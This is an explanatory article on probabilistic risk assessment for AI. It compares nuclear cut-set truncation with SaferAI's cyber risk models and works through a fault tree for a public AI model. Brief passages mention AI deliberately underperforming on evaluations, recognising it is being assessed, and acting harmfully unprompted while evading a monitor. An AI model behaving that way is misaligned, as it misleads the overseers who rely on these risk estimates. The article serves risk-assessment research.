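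The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's average should arguably give a wider range, so the team calculated how strongly the width of each expert's ranges correlated with the distance of their best guesses from the average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise together. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. They do not show which experts were right, since the whole group could be wrong. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline for the same factor, and another gave identical estimates for every task linked to one factor.

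The team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five cybersecurity experts and produce estimates for all nine scenarios. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human estimates.

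Because of these differences, the human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk from AI than the language model's did, in some cases more than ten times larger. The choice of estimator therefore affected the result far more than the cutoff did in the NRC's plant model. Murray and colleagues warn that the language model may systematically underestimate the total risk, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

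### Carrying the uncertainty into the total

The program turns each expert's range into a probability distribution. For quantities, its mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the fitted values are 10, 20 and 120 attackers, the mean is 35, so a high upper limit raises the mean well above the most likely value.

The program then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and calculates the damage. It repeats this many times. Using one expert per trial preserves any tendency an expert has to be pessimistic or optimistic about every factor.

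Each trial of the SaferAI calculation draws probabilities and multiplies them, so even a very rare attack contributes to the result. Choi and Cho's sampling method for fault trees draws the events themselves, so a rare event may never occur in the sample. The SaferAI calculation also keeps every modelled path in every trial, so a factor with a low best guess still counts in the trials where its value is high. Nuclear uncertainty calculations, by contrast, usually leave out any cut set that the solver dropped when it ran with the best estimates.

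The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about averages, not the variation between individual attacks. Murray and colleagues say that leaving out this variation probably underestimates the risk when a few extreme attacks cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling such cases separately.

The calculation also assumes that the benchmark results are accurate. If testers failed to bring out an AI's full abilities, or the AI deliberately performed badly, every scenario's estimate would be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other parameter if a model included it.

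### Bands instead of single values

A different approach is to estimate only the rough size of a probability. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that precise values are unrealistic for new or very rare harms. Their framework, PRA for AI, uses wide bands for likelihood and severity, such as one per order of magnitude. According to Murray and colleagues, the framework estimates a scenario's likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm.

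Giving each probability as a range makes it harder to justify dropping a scenario. Suppose a scenario's probability is the product of three others, each somewhere between 0.001 and 0.01. The product is then between 1e-9 and 1e-6. A cutoff of 1e-8 falls inside that range, so an analyst cannot say whether the scenario falls below the cutoff. If the analyst had entered 0.002 for each probability, the product would be 8e-9 and a solver would drop the scenario.

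The framework favours breadth over detail, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than a precise answer to the wrong one. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's characteristics, called aspects, which include its capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each aspect, they consider what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it could plausibly be and the others stayed the same. They then look at how pairs of aspects interact.

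The number of combinations rises quickly, with thirty aspects forming 435 pairs but 4,060 groups of three. For groups of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend cataloguing threats that people already know of or can think up, without checking every combination. The Reactor Safety Study similarly kept only cut sets of one or two events for independent failures. But some serious threats need more than two aspects, such as the framework's example of an attack that requires advanced reasoning, detailed cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access to a system.

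### Omission, screening and truncation

None of these AI risk models lists minimal cut sets and drops those below a numerical cutoff, and no published AI risk model seems to. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) mentions minimal cut sets in a footnote explaining nuclear fault trees, but not as part of a method for AI.

Current AI risk models are small enough to evaluate without a cutoff, and a program can easily evaluate one with ten factors in full. A cutoff would be more tempting for larger models. For example, an attack with 14 tactics and three possible techniques for each could succeed in about 4.8 million (3¹⁴) ways. A program could still calculate the total probability without listing them all if the tactics had no techniques in common, but shared techniques and common causes would make this harder.

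Bayesian networks, which SaferAI also uses, can represent such connections. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using them to decide when an AI-enabled threat has become serious enough to require action. But in a general Bayesian network, an event that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of conditions, so modellers have a strong reason to leave conditions out.

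The SaferAI method has one numerical threshold. To save work, the team does not ask experts how AI would change a step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time. AI could make such a step at most 1.18 times as likely to succeed, so skipping one loses little. But the threshold applies to each step separately, just as a cut-set cutoff applies to each cut set separately. If an attack had three steps at 85%, perfect AI assistance with all of them would make the attack 1.63 times as likely to succeed.

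A path to harm can disappear from a risk model in three ways:

| How the path is lost | What happens | How to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nobody thinks of the path | Search more widely for hazards, or learn from an incident |
| Screening | An analyst considers the path and leaves it out before the calculation | Review the reason for leaving it out |
| Truncation | The solver drops the path because its calculated value is below the cutoff | Lower the cutoff, or solve again with an event set to 1 |

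A convergence check can detect only truncation. AI risk modelers exclude low-probability paths mainly by omitting them or screening them out, so those paths have no calculated values to check.

Screening removes most of the possible scenarios from the SaferAI model. Murray and colleagues count 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack in their example classifications, but the cyber application models nine scenarios. The team preferred attacks that have been common, removed unrealistic scenarios and near-duplicates, and kept only those in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

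The judgement of what is realistic may go out of date as AI improves. Murray and colleagues say, for example, that amateur hackers generally cannot attack critical infrastructure, and their list contains no such scenario. But a model of AI risk should help us work out whether AI would let less skilled people carry out such attacks. They do examine this question for more capable attackers, by comparing attacks on small and large targets.

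Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent using a worm against self-driving cars. They think this may be justified for the next 12 months because new kinds of attack probably make up a fairly small part of the risk. Whether it is justified depends on the combined risk of the scenarios left out. If the other 551 combinations each carried 1% as much risk as an average modelled scenario, they would add 61% to the modelled total. Many overlap, so the real figure could be much lower, but nobody can tell without estimates for them. The team does not claim that its nine scenarios add up to the total risk.

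A model can also omit paths within a scenario it includes. Modellers can account for these by adding a "leak" to an OR gate, which is the probability that the attacker succeeds in some way the model does not list. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, while noting that they have not included every path. This choice matters most when the listed paths are improbable. If a tactic has two listed techniques, each with a 0.1 probability of success, together they give 0.19, and a leak of 0.05 would raise this to 0.23. If each technique has a probability of only 0.001, the same leak raises the result from 0.002 to 0.052, about 26 times as high.

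Screening has removed real dangers from nuclear assessments too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's head, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. According to Fleming's 2003 review for the NRC's advisory committee, this scenario had come up in the 1980s, but experts dismissed it. Dismissing it had the same effect on the calculated risk as giving it a frequency of zero, and changing the cutoff could not have brought it back.

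### What a workshop of 22 experts found

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, is based partly on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Murray and Wisakanto are co-authors, which means much of the paper's criticism comes from people who develop these methods.

The paper concludes that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because they include only a fraction of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can still help to compare safeguards or find the most important paths. It is less useful for showing that an AI system is safe enough, which requires an upper bound or a worst case. There is no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is sufficient.

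Workshop participants doubted that complex models are worthwhile when the data are so poor, since the extra detail can give a false impression of accuracy. Adding parameters also creates more possible dependencies, since five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45. Most current models assume that the parameters are independent. This is doubtful for AI, because a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection.

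Breaking a step into smaller ones can also lose paths that a broader estimate would have included. Murray and colleagues note that an expert who estimates whether a state's hackers can break into a network may implicitly count methods that a detailed model would miss. They therefore avoid splitting a step when choosing the parts would introduce more error than estimating the whole step at once.

The workshop also discussed who should supply the probabilities. Few people know both AI and a field such as biology or cybersecurity well. Professional forecasters might help, but it is unclear how well they can judge highly technical questions. Language models are cheaper and can give consistent, plausible estimates, but nobody has shown that those estimates are accurate. Jackson and colleagues also warn that using AI to estimate the dangers of AI could be circular, especially if future systems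 can recognise that they are part of an assessment.

Validation is harder than in engineering because the catastrophes these models describe have not happened. As a partial substitute, the paper suggests varying the inputs to see which ones affect the result. If a large change in a parameter barely changes the result, its exact value may be less important. This is reasonable for parameters in the model, but a path that someone has screened out cannot affect the result, even if the reason for excluding it was wrong. Comparing several models can reveal where they disagree, but they may all leave out the same path.

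Two other suggestions would help more with screening. One is to test individual steps by experiment, for instance by measuring how much an AI helps novice hackers with a task. The other is to record each assumption with its evidence, and to review the assumptions when a more capable AI or a new kind of attack appears. If the record included rejected scenarios, modellers could return to the case of amateurs attacking infrastructure when the facts changed.

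### The case for and against small guesses

A quantitative model needs a number for every event it contains. If an analyst refuses to guess and leaves an event out, every path that requires it gets a probability of zero. A small guess is usually better because later evidence can raise it, whereas no evidence can raise a probability of zero. For example, if an analyst gives a path a probability of 1 in 10,000 and then sees evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the path is real than if it isn't, the probability rises to about 9%.

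Other people can also challenge an explicit guess. Murray and colleagues tested this by giving a cybersecurity reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that an expert can catch a bad estimate when the number and the reasoning are visible, though the test involved only one reviewer. It gives little indication of whether reviewers would notice a missing scenario, because it covered only numbers already in the model.

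However, multiplying many guesses can produce a very wrong result even when each guess looks reasonable. If an attack has ten steps and every estimate is 20% too low, the estimated probability that the whole attack succeeds will be about nine times too low. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but experts who share assumptions may all err in the same direction.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post about SaferAI's work, argues that multiplying such estimates is much less informative than asking experts directly how much damage they expect. One reason is that the factors affect one another. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more people may attempt it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model this link between the probability of success and the number of attackers. However, separate estimates help experts who disagree about the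 total damage find out whether they differ about the number of attackers or about a particular step, which is hard to tell from the totals alone.

The strongest reason for caution is that a cutoff may later remove every path that contains a small guess. An analyst may have entered one in a million only to mean "unlikely, but we don't know". The result is the same as screening, except that nobody has decided to leave those paths out or recorded a reason.

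## A small AI fault tree: a guess that removes itself from the ranking

This example, small enough to check by hand, shows how a cutoff can drop an event from the ranking because of a guessed probability. A company offers an AI model to the public, and the top event is that the model causes or enables serious harm within a year. The system and all the probabilities are invented.

The company has four safeguards against misuse: a filter on users' requests, the model's own refusals, a filter on its answers, and staff who review suspicious accounts. We assume one serious attempt at misuse every year, so each safeguard's chance of failing on an attempt is also its chance of failing in a year. A thief could get around all four by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and running the model elsewhere. The model could also do something harmful that nobody asked for,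 in which case the company relies on an automatic monitor and on staff who can step in.

| Cut set | Basic events and their probabilities | Product | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input filter misses the request (0.05), model fails to refuse (0.02), output filter misses the answer (0.1), account review misses the user (0.2) | 2e-5 | 81.5% |
| 2 | One fault disables both filters (0.001), model fails to refuse (0.02), account review misses the user (0.2) | 4e-6 | 16.3% |
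| 3 | Thief steals the weights (1e-5), thief is able to do serious harm (0.05) | 5e-7 | 2.0% |
| 4 | Model acts harmfully unprompted (1e-4, a guess), monitor misses it (0.01, a guess), nobody intervenes in time (0.05) | 5e-8 | 0.2% |

The four products add up to 2.455e-5, or about 1 in 41,000 per year. The exact figure is slightly lower, at 2.453e-5, because the first two cut sets can occur together.

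The company can test its filters by sending thousands of requests through them and counting the misses, but it has no comparable record for unprompted harmful actions. Two years without such an incident would rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly probabilities above 0.78. The 1e-4 is therefore a guess, and so is the 0.01 for the monitor, which has never been tested on a real case.

### The total converges without the guesses

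The analyst starts with a cutoff of 1e-5 and lowers it by a factor of ten at a time.

| Cutoff | Cut sets kept | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-5 | 1 | 2.0e-5 | – |
| 1e-6 | 2 | 2.4e-5 | 20% |
| 1e-7 | 3 | 2.45e-5 | 2.1% |
| 1e-8 | 4 | 2.455e-5 | 0.2% |

At 1e-7, the change is below 5% and smaller than the previous one, so the model meets the nuclear criterion and the analyst can stop. The retained list has three cut sets and omits cut set 4. Estimating the missing share from the last two changes gives 0.24%, close to the true 0.2%.

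The importance ranking looks different. The table compares the full list with the one at a cutoff of 1e-7.

| Basic event | FV, full list | RAW, full list | RAW, cutoff 1e-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief steals the weights | 2.0% | 2,038 | 2,042 |
| One fault disables both filters | 16.3% | 163 | 163 |
| Model fails to refuse | 97.8% | 48.9 | 49.0 |
| Model acts harmfully unprompted | 0.2% | 21.4 | 1 |
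| Input filter misses the request | 81.5% | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Output filter misses the answer | 81.5% | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Account review misses the user | 97.8% | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Thief is able to do serious harm | 2.0% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Monitor misses the harmful action | 0.2% | 1.2 | 1 |
| Nobody intervenes in time | 0.2% | 1.04 | 1 |

On the full list, the unprompted action ranks fourth of ten by RAW. If it were certain to happen, cut set 4 would have a probability of 0.01 × 0.05, or 5e-4, and the total would be 21.4 times higher. On the retained list, its RAW is 1. The seven events that appear in the retained cut sets keep almost the same values.

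If the analyst had guessed 1e-9 instead of 1e-4, the RAW on the full list would still be 21.4, because RAW replaces the guess with 1. RAW is therefore good for deciding which guesses deserve attention, but only if the cut set is on the list. RAW still depends on the other guess in the cut set. If the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions instead of 1%, the RAW of the unprompted action rises to 201.

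### Why nobody improves the estimate

In nuclear practice, an event's importance affects how carefully analysts must estimate its probability. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), a report for the NRC, gives the rules. The ASME/ANS standard defines three levels of detail and realism. At the middle level, analysts need a mean and a probability distribution for each significant event (FV above 0.005 or RAW above 2). For other events, a single number is enough, and it may be a rough screening value.

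This saves work on the events that matter least, provided the first estimates are roughly right. In the AI example, it is circular. The low guess puts cut set 4 below the cutoff, which gives the unprompted action a RAW of 1, and an event with a RAW of 1 does not need a better estimate. On the full list, the unprompted action would count as significant, and the analyst would have to describe its uncertainty. The monitor's failure would still not count as significant, because its RAW is only 1.2. The standard's highest level avoids the problem by requiring a mean and a distribution for every basic event.

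Suppose the true probability of the unprompted action is 0.01, and the monitor misses it with a probability of 0.1. Cut set 4 then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 5e-5. The true total is 7.45e-5, about three times the figure the company published, and the company's list omits cut set 4, which is the most likely of the four routes to harm.

The two guesses account for 99.9% of this numerical shortfall. The cutoff lowered the published figure only from 2.455e-5 to 2.45e-5, but it also removed the line where a reviewer could have seen the guesses and objected to them.

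### Errors that multiply

The two guesses were too low by factors of 100 and 10, so their product was too low by a factor of 1,000. Three event probabilities that are each too low by a factor of 10 have the same effect, as the next table shows for cut set 4.

| Events in cut set 4 that are ten times too low | True value of cut set 4 | Share of the true total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5e-8 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 5e-7 | 2% |
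| 2 | 5e-6 | 17% |
| 3 | 5e-5 | 67% |

Smaller errors also matter. If all three estimates were too low by a factor of 3.8, cut set 4 would make up 10% of the total, and few people guessing at an event with no record could claim to be more accurate than that.

Testing one guess at a time can miss the problem. Suppose the company's limit is 5e-5 per year. If only the unprompted action is corrected, from 1e-4 to 0.01, the total rises to 2.95e-5. Correcting only the monitor's failure raises it to 2.5e-5. Each total is within the limit, but correcting both guesses gives 7.45e-5, which exceeds it.

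A cutoff makes overestimates and underestimates less likely to cancel across a large model, because reviewers who work from the retained list correct more of the overestimates. Suppose two scenarios each have a true probability of 1e-6, but the analyst guesses 1e-4 for one and 1e-8 for the other. The overestimated scenario goes to the top of the list, where somebody checks it and corrects it to 1e-6. A cutoff of 1e-7 removes the underestimated one, so nobody checks it. After the review, the model contains half of the true risk from the two scenarios.

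### Which number to enter for a wide guess

An expert who says "about one in ten thousand" may mean that the true value is as likely to be above that as below it, which makes 1e-4 the median. A cut-set calculation needs the mean. For instance, if the true probability is equally likely to be 1e-5 or 1e-3, the chance that the event happens is the average of the two, 5.05e-4. That is about five times their midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 1e-4.

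Analysts often describe uncertainty about a small probability with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Suppose the median is 1e-4 and the 95th percentile is 30 times higher, at 0.003. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so

σ = ln(30) / 1.645 = 2.07
mean = median × exp(σ²/2) = 1e-4 × 8.5 = 8.5e-4.

With the mean instead of the median, cut set 4 comes to 8.5e-4 × 0.01 × 0.05, or about 4.2e-7, so a cutoff of 1e-7 keeps it. The result depends on how wide the uncertainty is, expressed here as the range factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. The table uses the four range factors considered in the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) guide *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008).

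| Range factor | Mean divided by median | Cut set 4 with the mean entered | Kept at 1e-7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 6.2e-8 | No |
| 5 | 1.6 | 8.1e-8 | No |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.3e-7 | Yes |
| 30 | 8.5 | 4.2e-7 | Yes |

The analyst's choice of figure matters little for ordinary equipment with a narrow range, but for a guess it can determine whether the cut set is kept. EPRI therefore says that the point estimates in a PRA should be means.

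Experts may find such a mean too high because, with a range factor of 30, it lies at the 85th percentile of their own distribution. In typical nuclear assessments, the mean result is at about the 70th to 80th percentile, according to an NRC policy paper that Drouin and colleagues cite. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for a range and a most likely value, which can be lower than the mean. For this lognormal, the most likely value is 1.4e-6, and entering it would put cut set 4 at 7e-10. Their simulation avoids this problem because it uses the whole distribution, but an analyst who copied only the most likely values into a cut-set program would not.

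The mean accounts for the expert's uncertainty, but it depends heavily on the upper end of the distribution, where the expert knows least. Doubling the 95th percentile from 0.003 to 0.006 raises the mean from 8.5e-4 to about 0.002.

### Guesses that are wrong together

Even with means throughout, the product can be too low if the errors in two estimates are linked. Drouin and colleagues call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. Their example is a pair of valves that both have to fail. The analysts estimate both failure probabilities from the same data, so if one estimate is too low, the other is too low by the same factor. The probability that both fail is then X², where X is the uncertain failure probability of either valve, and its mean is

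mean of X² = (mean of X)² + variance of X.

In their figures, the mean of X is 0.0015, so multiplying the means gives 2.3e-6. The mean of X² is 6.0e-6, 2.7 times higher. They warn that a program that applies a cutoff to the lower figure may discard cut sets it should keep.

The same person may have made both guesses in cut set 4, and someone who is too confident that the model behaves well may also be too confident that the monitor would detect misbehavior. Suppose both guesses are medians with a range factor of only 3. Multiplying their means gives cut set 4 a probability of 7.8e-8, still below the cutoff. If the two errors are perfectly correlated, the true mean is 1.2e-7, just above it.

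Correlation matters more when the ranges are wide. EPRI calculated what share of the total must come from cut sets with two correlated events for the correlation to change the total by 10%. That share is about 18% with a range factor of 3, about 2% with a factor of 10, and much less than 1% with a factor of 30. A cut set that looks negligible may therefore matter if it consists of guesses with wide ranges from a single source.

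### Five remedies on the same tree

Any method that keeps cut set 4 would help here, so a fair test also has to include scenarios that are probably not worth keeping. Suppose the analyst adds 100 speculative scenarios. Each needs three guessed events, and each event has a probability of 0.001 and an upper estimate (95th percentile) of 0.01. The probability is then 1e-9 for each scenario and 1e-7 for all of them, or 0.4% of the total. For cut set 4, let the upper estimates be 0.003 for the unprompted action and 0.1 for the monitor.

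| Remedy | Cut set 4 | The 100 speculative scenarios | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the cutoff of 1e-7 to upper estimates | Kept, at 1.5e-5 | Kept, at 1e-6 each | Needs an upper estimate for every guess |
| Set guessed events to 1 while solving | Kept, at 0.05 | Kept, at 1 each | Longer list |
| Exempt cut sets that contain a guess | Kept, at 5e-8 | Kept, at 1e-9 each | Solver can discard very little |
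| Check convergence of the ranking | Appears at 1e-8 | Appear at 1e-9 | Extra runs, and may stop too early |
| Publish what the cutoff dropped | Reader can see it | Reader can see them | Does not change the result |

Applying the cutoff to upper estimates keeps cut set 4 in this example, even though the true probability of the unprompted action, 0.01, is more than three times the upper estimate. This works because the cut set's product only has to double to reach the cutoff. But the upper estimate is also a guess. An overconfident analyst who allowed only 20% above each best guess would get 7.2e-8 and still discard the cut set.

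Analysts should use upper estimates only to decide which cut sets to keep. If they also use these estimates in the final calculation, the total rises to 1.4e-4, and the speculative scenarios make up 72% of it. The FV of the model's failure to refuse drops from 98% to 17%, and each of the 100 scenarios outranks the theft of the weights. A company that followed this ranking would spend its money on the scenarios it knows least about. Drouin and colleagues quote the ASME/ANS standard, which allows for a similar distortion by advising that other significance thresholds may suit a hazard that analysts have deliberately estimated on the high side.

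Multiplying upper estimates also exaggerates the upper estimate for the whole scenario. If the three guesses in a speculative scenario are independent, the chance that all of them exceed their 95th percentiles is 1 in 8,000. For lognormal distributions, the 95th percentile of the product is 5.4e-8, whereas multiplying the three upper estimates gives 1e-6. A cutoff applied to the lower figure would drop all 100 scenarios. Using that figure is justified only if the errors are independent, which is doubtful when one person made all the guesses.

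### Setting the guesses to 1

Analysts can protect guesses from the cutoff the same way they protect operator errors, by temporarily raising their values. With both guesses set to 1, cut set 4 has a value of 0.05 and would survive any reasonable cutoff. The analyst then restores the means and calculates the total from the longer list of cut sets. This method doesn't need upper estimates, which could be set too low.

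The value should be the number 1, not the logical setting TRUE, which removes the event from the tree. With both guesses set to TRUE, cut set 4 shrinks to "nobody intervenes in time", with a probability of 0.05. The guessed events no longer appear in it, so the analyst cannot restore their probabilities. The solver would also delete any other cut set that contained the failure to intervene, because that cut set would no longer be minimal. Drouin and colleagues advise against TRUE for this kind of test because it can lose cut sets. The NRC advises using TRUE for equipment that has actually failed, but in that case there is no probability to restore.

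Setting the guesses to 1 is also more selective than exempting every cut set that contains a guess from truncation. Suppose the unprompted action also appears in a cut set with six ordinary failures, each with a well-measured probability of 0.01. Setting the guess to 1 gives this cut set a probability of 1e-12. Its true probability can't be higher, so the solver can safely drop it, but an exemption would keep it. If the action combined with five safeguards that could each fail in 20 ways, an exemption would keep all 3.2 million cut sets, however improbable the failures were.

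If Duflot and colleagues' two-threshold rule treats one event at a time as certain, it is even more selective, but it would keep cut set 4, which reaches 5e-4 when the unprompted action is certain.

No version of this remedy saves much work when nearly every event is a guess. The speculative scenarios consist only of guesses, so each has a value of 1 during solving and survives any cutoff. The analyst also has to decide which estimates count as guesses, which is hard in an AI model. For example, the 0.05 probability that a thief could do serious harm also rests largely on judgement.

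### From a guess to a question

The same calculation can show whether a guess could affect a decision. Drouin and colleagues divide the highest acceptable total by the calculated one. If an event's RAW is below that ratio, the event cannot push the total over the limit by itself, even if it is certain to occur. In their example, the CDF is 3e-5 and the limit is 5e-5, so the highest acceptable RAW is 1.7.

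The company's limit is 5e-5 and the total is 2.455e-5, so the highest acceptable RAW is 2.04. The unprompted action fails this test on the full list, where its RAW is 21.4, but passes on the retained list, where its RAW is 1. Using the retained list, the analyst would conclude that the action's probability cannot matter.

When an event fails the test, the analyst can calculate how probable the event would have to be for the total to reach the limit. For the unprompted action, that probability is 0.051 if the estimate for the monitor is right and 0.0051 if the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. Experts may find it easier to say whether the probability could be as high as 5%, or 0.5%, than to choose a number between 1e-6 and 0.01. If they cannot rule out 0.5%, the company has a good reason to test its monitor.

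On its own, the monitor's failure passes the test, with a RAW of 1.2. Adding or multiplying the two RAWs would suggest a combined increase by a factor of about 23 to 26, but when both events are certain, the total rises by a factor of 2,038. Drouin and colleagues therefore recommend setting all events that share a doubtful assumption to 1 at the same time and solving the whole model again.

Setting an event's probability to 1 is a demanding test for a guess of one in ten thousand. EPRI's guide gives a milder example, in which analysts assume that a component has a 0.5 probability of failing in a harsh environment and somebody suggests 1.0. Under the guide, analysts should consider the effect of certain failure if the 0.5 has no clear basis. That only doubles the probability, while the AI analyst multiplies it by 10,000. The guide requires analysts to examine only those alternatives that are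 broadly accepted among experts and have at least as good a technical basis as the original. For unprompted harmful actions, the original guess may have no better basis than the alternatives, in which case this rule cannot narrow them down.

### Finding events that never appear

Checking whether the ranking converges is easy, but it can fail in the same way as the check on the total. In the example, lowering the truncation limit one more step, from 1e-7 to 1e-8, brings the unprompted action into the ranking in fourth place. If the guess had been 1e-6, cut set 4 would have a value of 5e-10, so the analyst would get identical rankings at 1e-7, 1e-8 and 1e-9 and would probably stop before the action appeared.

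A simpler check, which needs no extra runs, is to compare the basic events in the tree with those on the retained list. At a cutoff of 1e-7, three of the ten events are missing, including both guesses. The analyst can then set the missing events to 1, separately and in groups, to see whether any of them matter. The check misses an event that is still on the list because of another cut set, so it works best for rare events that appear in only one or two places.

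Even if the dropped cut sets are too numerous to print, the company can publish the missing names and the guesses behind them, which gives people outside the company a chance to correct the guesses. Drouin and colleagues expect something similar from designers of reactors that haven't been built yet. These designers have no operating record, so they have to document their assumptions and check them once the information becomes available.

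A published bound on the dropped probability is less useful for this purpose. FIGSEQ, one of the programs that Bouissou and colleagues compared, follows sequences of failures and drops improbable ones. It calculates an upper bound by counting every dropped sequence as a failure. For their emergency power system without repairs, over 100 hours, the best estimate was 3.448e-6 and the upper bound was 3.453e-6, so at most 0.15% was missing. For the AI tree, a similar bound would show that the cutoff removed 5e-8. That figure would be correct for the probabilities entered, but it would reassure readers about a cut set whose actual probability is 1,000 times higher.

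### When no cutoff is necessary

The simplest solution for this tree is to list all four cut sets. Its ten basic events have only 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. Bouissou and colleagues took less than a second to find all 53,137 cut sets of a much larger model, the no-repair version of their power supply model, which has about 80 basic events. An AI risk model of similar size and structure needs no cutoff, and its developers should calculate it in full before deciding which results to print.

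A guess can still drop out when the results are printed. Cut set 4 is at the bottom of a list sorted by probability, and a report that shows only the cut sets making up 99% of the total would leave it out. A separate table of guessed events, sorted by RAW, would put the unprompted action first.

When a model has too many cut sets to list in full, the safest of the five remedies is to set the guessed probabilities to 1 while solving, as long as the analyst restores their mean values before calculating the total. If the resulting list is too long, the analyst can shorten it by using upper estimates instead of 1, with a written reason for each estimate.
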